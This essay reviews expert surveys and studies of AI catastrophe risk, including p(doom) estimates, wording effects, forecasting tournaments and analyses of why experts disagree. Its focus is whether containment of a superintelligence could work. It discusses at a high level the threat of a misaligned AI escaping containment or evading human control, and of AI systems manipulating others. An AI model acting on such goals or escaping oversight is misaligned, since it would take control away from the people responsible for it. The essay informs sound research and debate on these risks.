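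In the 2024 survey, the mean across all three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as the 18.3% for the general question. If the control question again got higher answers, the question with the time limit must have got lower ones.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that these differences matter little, because every version of the question in 2023 had a median of at least 5%, as did a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. This reasonably supports the claim that many respondents take the danger seriously. A precise figure such as 10% is much harder to defend, since one change of wording doubled the median.

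Wording affects predictions about AI progress even more. In 2024, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself does not know why the gap is so large.

### What a probability of catastrophe leaves out

None of these questions is about whether containment would work. Two researchers could both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still disagree about containment. One might think there is a 10% chance that anyone will build a dangerous superintelligence, but that nobody could contain it. The other might be certain that someone will build one, but think containment has a 90% chance of stopping it.

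The question about human inability to control AI is also ambiguous. A researcher might give a low figure because they expect people to keep control, or because they expect an uncontrolled AI to be friendly. Surveys would be more informative if they asked separately how likely a developer is to build a system that would try to escape, how likely its barriers are to hold for a year, and how likely people are to stop it if the barriers fail. Carlsmith's report similarly breaks its estimate of about 5% into separate premises.

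Even then, the answers would be opinions about a system nobody has built. An engineer can have an informed opinion about whether a bridge will hold because many similar bridges have stood or collapsed.

### Smaller samples and individual estimates

Other groups give very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, whose mean estimate was 50.5% before the event began. They had chosen to attend, and they were asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded". The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and some thought too little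 was known to give a figure.

Well-known researchers differ even more in their "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at less than 0.01%. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%. People do not always mean the same catastrophe when they use the term.

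In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is a much stronger claim than the survey's median of 10%, which had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment.

Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about one half, although he thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his estimate, which comes from a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. The organisers approached people they knew and admit that the group is not representative.

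AI systems give more uniform answers than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the models' estimates averaged 10.2% at their default settings, and that 88% of their answers gave loss of control as the main cause. But the models were trained on human writing, including arguments about this subject, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

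### The dangers that worry researchers most

Many researchers are more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI escaping. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher could consistently think that extinction is 10% likely and worry more about something that is already happening.

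*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the period from 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Concentration of power, which containment would do little to prevent, came second with 23.5%.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 survey, 34% preferred a faster pace over the next five years, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The difference may reflect a real change of opinion, but the two surveys' results are not directly comparable.

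### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of existential risk differ so much, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field found two main groups. One sees AI as a tool people can control and tends to think the risk is low, while the other sees it as an agent people cannot control and tends to think the risk is high.

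If AI is only a tool, there is little need to contain it, and if it is an uncontrollable agent, containment will fail. The case for making containment the main protection therefore depends on a position between these two views, in which an AI may have dangerous goals but people can still restrain it.

Many of the experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were the least worried. Learning about the arguments might make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned are more likely to read about them. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving some experts a balanced account of the arguments and comparing their later answers with a control group's.

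### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what experts say instead of asking them for numbers. They used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. They first published the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

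The models identified the chain of premises behind each conclusion, including any the speaker had left unstated. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Example of a disagreement | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
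|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Would friendly AI systems make a failure recoverable? | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up? | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | Have people always found countermeasures to new technologies? | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Would it be bad if AI replaced humanity? | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. The speakers talked a lot about current facts but disagreed about them much less often than about causes and forecasts. So more information about today's systems may not bring the two sides together unless it also helps predict what later systems will do.

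LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be terrible, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences as it does. He thinks a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more.

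Loss of control is the main theme of the pessimistic arguments. Fourteen chains of argument, from 12 speakers, rely on the idea that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans, and 11 rely on the idea that technology is advancing faster than human oversight. On the other side, 10 chains rely on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and six on the idea that AI would lack the drives that might lead it to harm people, because people design it.

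These numbers do not measure how common each view is among experts, because the host chose the guests and one guest could provide several chains. The optimistic arguments are not a defence of containment, since both of the common ones imply that people will not need to contain a hostile superintelligence any time soon.

### Forecasters who kept disagreeing

Koçak and colleagues point out that experts who discussed AI risk with their opponents for months moved little towards agreement. In one such project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.12%.

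The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by only about one percentage point. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about when AI could become dangerous. If the sceptics are right, people have longer to improve containment, but they may eventually need it to work against equally dangerous AI.

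The institute also runs a continuing panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, asking them for specific predictions about AI and then measuring how accurate they were. Insider.gr, summarising a Bloomberg article, reports that the panel was asked in late spring 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies do.

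Measuring forecasters' accuracy improves on asking people for their opinions once, because it can show over the next few years whose predictions about AI progress deserve more trust. It helps much less with containment, because someone can be very good at predicting how many companies will use AI in 2030 but have no relevant experience predicting whether a superintelligence could escape containment.
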